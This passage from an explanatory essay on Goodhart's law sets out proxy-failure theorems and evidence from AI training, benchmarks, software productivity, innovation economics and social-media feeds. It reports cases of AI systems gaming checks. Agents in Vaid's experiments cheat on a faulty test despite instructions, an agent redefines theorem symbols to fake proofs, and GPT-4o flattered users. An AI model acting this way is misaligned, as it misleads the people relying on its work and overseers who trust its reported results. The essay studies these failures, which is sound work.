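The outcome can be very different if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Suppose a fund scores applications whose true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. The score is exact in 99% of cases and at least 1 point too high in the other 1%. The overall chance of an error larger than x points, where x is at least 1, is 1 in 100x².

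A score above 3 could come from an application whose true quality is above 3, which has a chance of about 1 in 740, or from an error above 3, which has a chance of 1 in 900. If the fund doubles the cut-off to 6, an error above the cut-off becomes only four times rarer, but true quality above it becomes more than a million times rarer. Nearly every application that passes the new cut-off does so because of an error in its score. The average true quality of the selected applications is about 1.9 points at a cut-off of 3, but only 0.4 at a cut-off of 6. If the errors had been normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the averages would have been 1.8 and 3.2.

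The two kinds of error look almost equally harmless under moderate selection, so a fund that had only used a cut-off of 3 would have had little warning that stronger selection could do harm.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results for errors independent of the goal. If the error's tail is heavy enough, and heavier than the goal's, the average goal value of the selected options falls back to the average for all options as the cut-off rises. If the error's tail is very light and the goal has no upper limit, the average for the selected options grows without limit.

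The word "catastrophic" is misleading here. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the post from which the paper grew, pointed out that getting no benefit from optimisation only brings you back to where you started. The reply was that the word echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a term for AI systems losing an old skill when they learn a new one, and that nothing worse can happen when the error is independent of the goal. In that case, an option with a higher goal value always has at least as good a chance of clearing the cut-off, so the options that clear it can't be worse on average than options chosen at random.

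Harm in that sense requires errors that depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the worst options tend to have the largest errors in their favour. The goal is never negative and averages 1 overall, but in one version it averages about 0.0001 among options that score above 100 on the proxy. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster in this case if the error has a lighter tail. The case proves that a strong effect is possible, but Majka and El-Mhamdi chose the dependence to produce it.

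Dependence seems likely in practice. Another reader of the post gave the example of smiling faces, which are a good sign of happy people until someone fills the world with smiling models of people. The error there is concentrated in the unusual options that heavy optimisation selects, rather than added to each option as random noise.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that selecting on a proxy works well if the errors depend on the true value. Suppose true value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for options within 1 point of the average, which get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. At a very high cut-off, almost every selected option is one of these middling options with a lucky error, so its true value is at most 1. If every option had the same normal errors, the true value of the selected options would grow without limit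 as the cut-off rises, so measuring the best options more accurately makes the selection worse.

### Where to draw the lines

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, define "weak" and "strong" differently, by the correlation among the selected options. The effect is weak if the correlation falls to about zero and strong if it becomes negative. They also call the effect infinite if the average goal falls without limit. Some cases therefore get different labels in the two papers.

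| Case | What happens to the goal | Label in El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Label in Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, normal error | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Goal spread evenly from 0 to 1, exponential error | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Goal spread evenly from 0 to 1, power-law error | Rises, then falls back to its average | Strong | Weak |
| Goal with no lower limit, heavier-tailed errors on worse options | Eventually falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

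A power law is a common kind of heavy tail in which doubling the size of an error always divides its probability by the same factor. The third row matters most for arguments about progress. More optimisation past the peak makes things worse, which a critic could reasonably call harmful, but people never end up worse off than if they had chosen at random, so a defender could reasonably call the effect a waste.

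El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. If errors are heavy-tailed and the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, they advise against choosing fewer than about half of the options. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few measures of anything people care about are that closely correlated with it. But the rule is far from universal. In one of their own cases, where the goal also follows a power law, the rule would put the danger point at about 1 option in 256, but the correlation turns negative only at about 1 in 4 million.

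El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails are common where a system changes its own surroundings. In a simulation, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards what they have already seen. The proxy understates how easily those tastes shift, but it still correlates with the goal at 0.8. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the best available scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

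### What each remedy has to measure

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the simplest remedy is for the robot to hold constant every feature the proxy omits. Any gain on a well-chosen proxy is then a real gain. But the robot has to track everything people value, including the features they left out of the proxy because they couldn't measure them.

Another remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a little extra budget would add four times as much value if the robot spent it on beauty, so the person should switch the proxy to beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated switches can lead to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy must include the features on which extra resources would add the most and the least value, and the robot must hold the other features constant. Neth replies that this requires knowing how much every feature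 contributes to true value in every state, and someone with that knowledge would have little need for a proxy.

A less demanding version of their remedy yields only gradual improvement. The proxy covers the features that currently matter most, and the robot may lower the others, but it must not waste resources. This works only if the person revises the proxy often enough to keep up with the robot's changes to the world. If technology resembles the robot, the speed of correction matters as well as its quality.

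Using several proxies reduces random error. Averaging four proxies with independent errors of equal size cuts the variance of the error to a quarter of that of a single proxy. As Neth points out, averaging doesn't help with a feature that all four omit. Heavy-tailed errors would also still dominate at a high enough cut-off. Majka and El-Mhamdi think that good rules for combining proxies could be important, but leave them to future work.

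The least demanding remedy is to stop in time. Neth's version, "chill optimization", requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. When they start to get worse, people stop, look for a better proxy and try again. Even this can be hard, since a decline may have some other cause, and harm may appear years after the optimisation that caused it. Delayed harm is a particular problem for this remedy because people would still see an improvement when they should stop.

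In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for deciding when to stop training an AI system without observing the goal. The rule treats the proxy and the goal as directions, and requires an upper bound on the angle between them. Training may go on for too long if the bound is too low, or stop while performance on the goal is still improving if the bound is cautious. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), Maier, Maier and David argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to do harm, because that would require a mathematical description of the goal. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on optimisation, but it is hard to know where to set that limit without knowing where the harm starts.

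AI developers often use a softer limit. They train a system to score well on a reward model (a model trained to predict human judgements) but penalise it for departing too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective. The system can behave as before in all but a tiny fraction of cases, and in those produce something that the reward model scores extremely high. Its average score then rises enormously, but the penalty stays small because its overall behaviour hardly changes. People gain nothing from the higher score. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models by scoring tens of thousands of pieces of text. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. This is reassuring about those two models, but they warn that real errors are probably not independent of the goal, and that future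 reward models could have heavier tails.

### What the theorems leave open

Most of these results describe a limit, in which the robot has finished optimising or the cut-off has become extremely high. They don't establish how long it takes to reach that limit. Neth accepts that optimising a proxy may improve things in the short run, and that a claim about the short run would need stronger assumptions about how the optimisation proceeds. Every theorem above is consistent with a technology whose sales track its benefits for a century before the two diverge.

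The proxy also has to stay fixed, but sales do not, because a new tax, a ban or a change in taste alters which products sell. Such changes might work like the revisions in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, or they might come too late.

And harm doesn't always follow. It depends on where people start, how low the omitted features can go, how heavy the tails are and how the errors relate to the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closest to a general proof of harm, for a highly capable AI with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. They assume that doing nothing in particular is fairly safe, while single-mindedly pursuing an arbitrary objective would be disastrous. Under their conditions, a safe objective must contain at least

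D / p

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a given outcome, taking the most attainable one, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If D were 2.3 bits and p were one in a million, the designer would need to supply 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures, perhaps terabytes to specify one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to cover, but these are illustrative, not measured. Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas people and AI systems generalise all the time. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and they argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive.

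They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. No matter how little information the designer can supply about people's wishes, some proxy combined with some moderate level of optimisation pressure will improve on the starting point. This requires only that options which looked equally good at the outset sometimes differ in how good they really are. The proof doesn't show how to find the right proxy or the right amount of pressure.

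## Proxy failure measured in AI training and use

The theorems don't show how much optimisation it takes to cause harm in practice. AI training is the best place to measure this, because researchers can increase optimisation step by step and record both the proxy and something close to the goal. They can also repeat a run with one thing changed, which nobody could do with the Hanoi rat bounty.

### The "gold" reward model

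Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. By 2022 developers had often noticed that too much of this training made answers worse, but nobody had measured the effect carefully because that would have required a huge number of human judgements.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), instead of human judges, to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices. The smaller model's score was the proxy, and the gold model's score stood in for the goal.

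They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes n answers to the same question and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell as the pressure increased. Two formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

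Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those the system gave before optimisation. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score starts at zero, α reflects the benefit of moving away from the starting point, and β reflects how quickly that benefit wears off. By the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, beyond which the answers score lower than they did before optimisation.

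In best-of-n sampling, d depends only on n and grows slowly, from about 2.4 for the best of 1,000 answers to about 3.2 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. If β halves and α stays the same, the best-of-n peak is twice as high and occurs at twice the distance. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Surprisingly, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not overoptimize the proxy any sooner. The usual penalty for departing from the original behaviour worked no better than stopping early.

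Another option is to collect fresh judgements from time to time and retrain the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, the formula implies that splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore raises the score as much as going from two to four.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They thought their systems were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that stronger ones might not follow the same curves.

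The main limitation is that the gold standard is itself a model. The experiment measures the gap between a small model and a large one, but not the gap between the large model's judgements and what people want. The two models may also make the same mistakes, which the gold score would not reveal.

Later work suggests that the rise and fall also occurs in other set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and uses another AI system, GPT-4, as the judge. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course on this kind of training, describes the recurring pattern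 of such runs, in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

### Users who liked the wrong thing

A similar problem affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

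The pre-release checks had the same weakness. Automated evaluations looked good, but none tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the version because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

Like sales, the ratings came from the people the product was meant to help, but they were still misleading. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users can find it hard to tell a pleasant answer from a useful one when they first read it.

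### Legal answers with no answer in them

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) chose a proxy that was almost certain to fail so that they could observe how it failed. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, regardless of whether its answers were correct. They also recorded a "true reward" of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, but didn't use it in training.

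During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. The model answered 50% of 320 test questions correctly before training and 7% afterwards. Nearly all of this drop occurred because it gave a usable answer only 11% of the time, down from 90%. Its average response had grown from 107 words to 193, and responses were hitting a length limit that cut off the final line, where the "yes" or "no" belonged. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model had also learnt to avoid committing itself, but a test with a longer limit could settle that.

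The remaining answers were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before, but there were only about 35 of them. The model may have kept whatever legal ability it had, though it was originally not much better than chance.

The true reward is a poor measure of the damage. It fell only slightly, from an average of 0.10 before training, when the model answered 50% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, to 0.035 afterwards, when it answered about 7% correctly and 4% incorrectly. But a client who used to get an answer nine times in ten would now get one about one time in ten.

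### Cheating that spreads

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Recent AI systems are capable of this, and many now work in teams, where they can learn it from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

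The OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put copies of it into teams that shared a record of all submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". In these teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, the statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated once it was removed from their instructions. This is close to a minimal demonstration of Goodhart's law, because the test and the rule against cheating stayed the same and only the statement that the test decided the outcome changed.

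Correcting the record afterwards only partly helped. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both gives permission and shows how to cheat, and that a rejection removes only the permission. Warnings from honest agents worked better when nobody had accepted the cheat. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

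Vaid also placed a single cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but when they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. But when agents moved to a new problem within one conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record.

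Braganza's simulation of competition on a proxy assumed that newcomers copy successful practices, and such copying occurred in these experiments. But the pressure didn't determine the result. Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This resembles Burns's example of doctors who share their hospital's goal.

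In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case where nobody planted one. One agent in a team working on mathematical proofs found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them, and the team soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. It is unclear how far contagion explains such incidents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that agents that shared exploits on a message board would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

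### Benchmarks that wear out

Developers judge AI systems by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in open-source software, and a model solves a problem if its repair passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after experts had checked every problem, and at the time its scores were a strong sign of progress. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting those scores.

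The first reason was that many tests were unfair. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In one case the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. The flawed problems made up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem except those would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. The flaws had been there from the start, but they mattered much less when most failures came from the models' own mistakes.

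The second reason was that the problems and their solutions were public and had ended up in new models' training data. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of a problem or its solution from memory. One of them, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly.

This spoiled the measure but did not necessarily harm the goal. Models may well have become better programmers over the same period, but the scores could no longer show by how much. OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has fewer of these problems. Such flaws are common. The research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026 and judged three to be flawed and one to be sound, but lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

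Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the six met it, and Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

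In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each company's previous model had averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new model improved on both the index and the real work, while OpenAI's improved only on the index. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them as schools train pupils for an exam.

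The gap doesn't prove that anyone did so here. An index can hide real differences in ability. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. The October round also had only 11 tasks, and another test of professional work reverses the newer pair's ranking. OpenAI puts Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable on that test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

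### Much more code, slightly more software

Outside benchmarks, the most direct evidence on what AI adds to a finished product comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that carry out whole tasks alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all of these tools on output, from the smallest units of work to the finished product.

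| Measure | Level with AI tools (without them = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights for code and human effort, a 180% increase in code would raise output by 24%, and an unlimited increase would raise it by only 26%.

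The number of releases is also a proxy. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need longer to find the good ones. The data don't show which, and they don't cover software that companies write for internal use.

The benefit shrank at each stage but never became a loss, so this failure is milder than the one Gao and colleagues found. A manager who judged AI tools by lines of code would greatly overestimate their value, but would be right that they helped. There is also no sign that pressure on the proxy caused the gap. Presumably few of these developers earned anything by making more commits, so the measure was a poor guide to finished software even without much incentive to game it.

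### Where the proxy kept helping

The most important counterexample is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text before any reward model is involved. Hardly anyone wants those predictions for their own sake, but better prediction has gone together with better translation, programming and reasoning over many generations of models. Optimising this proxy much harder has so far made the models much more useful.

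AI models also improve at some tasks that their developers didn't target. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots, even on tasks that Anthropic had never explicitly trained it to do. It scored 64.9% on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for the previous version. Training to the test is unlikely to explain progress on tasks outside the training.

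None of this guarantees that the proxy will keep helping, because every run in Gao and colleagues' experiments also seemed to be going well before its peak. Maier and colleagues think that, under strong optimisation, the goal plausibly falls by default as the proxy rises, but the evidence so far is more mixed. Gao and colleagues could predict the later part of a curve from the earlier part, but only because they had a gold score to fit.

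### From training runs to technology

These experiments support one step in the argument about progress by confirming that a fixed proxy can work well under moderate pressure and do harm under strong pressure, even if no one's motives change. They can't establish how often this happens, because researchers went looking for failures and sometimes designed the setup to allow them. For example, Sahoo and Shenk left correctness out of the reward, and Vaid used a broken test. A collection of such results therefore overrepresents failures, just as a list of harmful inventions overrepresents harm.

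Technology outside the laboratory also has no gold score, so if well-being had already begun to fall while sales kept rising, nobody would have a curve showing where well-being peaked.

AI training probably puts more pressure on a single proxy than most technologies face, because a training run, unlike a market, applies one fixed proxy over and over. But its failures are often much easier to undo. The maker of a pesticide can't take it back out of the soil, whereas OpenAI noticed the trouble with GPT-4o within days of the release and restored the earlier version in about 24 hours, because the model ran on computers it controlled.

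## Whether markets steer invention towards what people need

Firms usually pay for research only if they expect to profit from the result, so expected profit is the closest thing to a proxy that determines which commercial technologies get developed. Whether this serves people depends on how closely profit follows what they value.

Profit steers invention. Economists call this *directed technical change*, and Daron Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) reviews the evidence. When the potential market for a type of drug grows by 1%, companies introduce about 4% more new non-generic drugs of that type. Between 1986 and 1993, changes in American policy enlarged or secured the market for several vaccines, and clinical trials for them became about 2.5 times as likely. Carmakers patent more electric and hybrid technology, and less petrol-engine technology, when taxes raise the price of fuel.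 When shale gas made natural gas cheap in the United States, green patenting declined.

### When profit is a good proxy

Profit depends on what buyers will pay, which is a good guide to welfare only under certain conditions. At least five of these conditions affect the direction of research.

- Buyers know what they are getting. In the 2010s Americans spent over $30 billion a year on dietary supplements and about $10 billion on antibiotics, although Acemoglu notes that no well-established studies show that supplements work. If buyers can't tell the difference, a firm can earn as much from a product that seems to work as from one that does.
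- There are no externalities. The price of petrol usually leaves out much of the damage from carbon dioxide, so improving petrol engines pays too well compared with developing alternatives.
- Markups are equal. A markup is the amount by which the price exceeds the cost of making one more unit, and high markups attract research even where the benefit to patients or customers is no greater. For example, American patents last for a fixed term, and drugs that prevent cancer or treat it early need long trials, which leave less time to sell them at a high price. The economist Eric Budish and colleagues found that this draws research towards late-stage treatments.
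- People would endorse their own choices on reflection. A firm that profits from a habit its customers wish they didn't have will pay for research that strengthens the habit.
- Purchasing power is fairly spread. Medical research responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. Plant breeders likewise concentrate on the pests of the United States and other Western countries. The economists Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry estimate that research better suited to farming conditions in poorer countries could raise world agricultural output by about 58%.

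When producers have different markups, an inventor's decisions can also affect welfare by moving labour and materials between them. But according to *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026), the inventor gains almost nothing from this effect and so has no reason to consider it.

Even if all five conditions held, the pursuit of profit would lead too many researchers to work on the most rewarding problems, as *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows. Suppose two researchers can each work on a problem worth $15 million or one worth $10 million. One researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either problem, and two working independently on the same problem have a 75% chance of solving it. If both choose the larger problem and are equally likely to get the reward, each can expect about $5.6 million. Switching to the smaller problem would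 lower a researcher's expected reward to $5 million, so both stay with the larger one. Their work then has an expected value of $11.25 million, compared with $12.5 million if they had split up.

When a second researcher takes up a problem, much of their expected gain comes from reducing the first researcher's chance of solving it first. Patents don't prevent this, because they reward whoever finds a solution and don't give anyone the exclusive right to work on a problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising the less profitable lines of research.

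### A model of two competing technologies

Acemoglu concentrates on externalities and markups because they can, in principle, be measured. In his model, a fixed number of scientists choose between two technologies that provide similar goods, such as energy from fossil fuels and from clean sources. Scientists earn the profit on whatever they invent, so they move to the technology that pays better. As that technology advances, its product becomes cheaper and further advances pay less. The market settles where both technologies pay equally well.

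This balance can fail if past advances in a technology make further ones much easier. All the scientists then end up working on one technology, which may be the worse one.

Acemoglu compares the market's balance with the choice of a planner who can assign scientists but can't change prices or taxes. The planner counts the whole value of what the technologies produce, instead of only the inventors' profit, and subtracts the harm to others. Call the technology that the market favours too much technology 2, and its alternative technology 1. For the ratio of technology 2 to technology 1,

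planner's ratio / market's ratio = [(s₁ / s₂) × (1 − τ₂) / (1 − τ₁)]^k

Here s is markup as a share of the price, and τ is the harm an advance does to others as a fraction of its benefit. The exponent k is larger when the two technologies are closer substitutes and when past advances help more with future ones. If the markups are equal and neither technology harms others, the right-hand side is 1 and the market gets the direction right.

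In health care, technology 1 is preventive and technology 2 is curative (used after a disease has begun). Acemoglu estimates that markups make up about 63% of the price of curative products and 32% of the price of preventive ones. Curative products therefore earn about twice as much profit per dollar of sales, so s₁ / s₂ is one half. With k at about 1.2, the planner's ratio of curative to preventive technology is about 0.44 times the market's (0.43 before rounding).

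### How large the distortions might be

The table gives Acemoglu's main estimates. Paired figures come from data at five-year and ten-year intervals. The market's ratio is based on patent counts, and multiplying it by the estimated distortion gives the planner's ratio.

| Technologies compared | Market's ratio | Planner's ratio | Planner's ratio / market's ratio | Welfare cost of the market's choice |
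|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation to other technology | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.79–0.82 | about 1% |
| Curative to preventive health technology | 16.2 | 7.0–7.3 | 0.43–0.45 | 5–6% of health consumption |
| Fossil-fuel to clean energy technology | 2.2 | 1.0–1.3 | 0.44–0.57 | 2–3% |

Even the planner would therefore have about seven curative patents for every preventive one.

The harm from automation in these figures is the drop in earnings, typically about 15%, for workers who lose their jobs. If only half of the workforce stands to lose that much, the automation ratio rises to around 0.9 and the welfare cost falls to 0.2%.

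The health figures are based on the assumption that unequal markups are the only problem. Acemoglu also tries a different approach, using 71 medical technologies, in which a dollar spent on prevention buys about 60% more healthy life than a dollar spent on cure. The planner's ratio is then closer to the market's, at 0.58 to 0.59, but the welfare loss is much higher, at 17 to 18%.

The energy figures count only climate damage within the United States, at about $26 per tonne of carbon dioxide. If worldwide damage were counted, at $185 per tonne, the planner would almost abandon research on fossil fuels. The calculated welfare gain would then be equivalent to multiplying consumption by several thousand or more, so the model is evidently unreliable for changes that large.

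Acemoglu calls the whole exercise "purely suggestive" and urges "ample caution". Caution is most necessary with the health estimate, because he had no detailed data on how research shifts between prevention and cure and instead used data on how medical articles follow the burden of 279 diseases. Whenever one technology has a higher markup or does more harm, the formula gives a ratio below 1, and the data on research only determine how far below. The fact that all three fields show a distortion in the expected direction is therefore not independent evidence.

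### Choices that people would not endorse

The model assumes that people benefit from what they buy, apart from any harm to others. It relies on *revealed preference*, which is what people's choices suggest they want, rather than *stated preference*, which is what they say they want when asked.

Researchers can compare what is profitable with what people need on social media, because they can change what users see and then ask them about it. But social media is an unfavourable test for markets. Users mostly don't pay, and platforms sell their attention to advertisers, so profit depends on *engagement* (clicks, replies and time spent) rather than on what users would pay for the service.

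*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) describes 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers selected them because they showed this gap, so the study can't establish how common it is.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on a larger scale in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is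 a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Users' rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, even though its choice of political tweets went against users' stated preferences. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement failed only partially as a proxy for what they wanted.

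Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Stated preference is a proxy too, and ranking by it could make people's feeds more one-sided. This effect may be avoidable, because when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the user's own side did not increase. They had only about 20 tweets per user, so a platform with millions to choose from might get different results.

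The audit covered one moment, but later experiments lasted for weeks or months. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but did not significantly change their well-being. It also made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations.

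People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable shift back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to users continuing to follow accounts that the algorithm had led them to follow. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes an experiment with about 1,500 participants, which also found that simple changes to the selection and ranking of posts could affect what people believed. These findings are a problem for using revealed preference to measure welfare. If a product changes what its users believe and whom they follow, their later choices partly reflect the product's influence, so a firm can't treat those choices as independent evidence that it gave people what they wanted.

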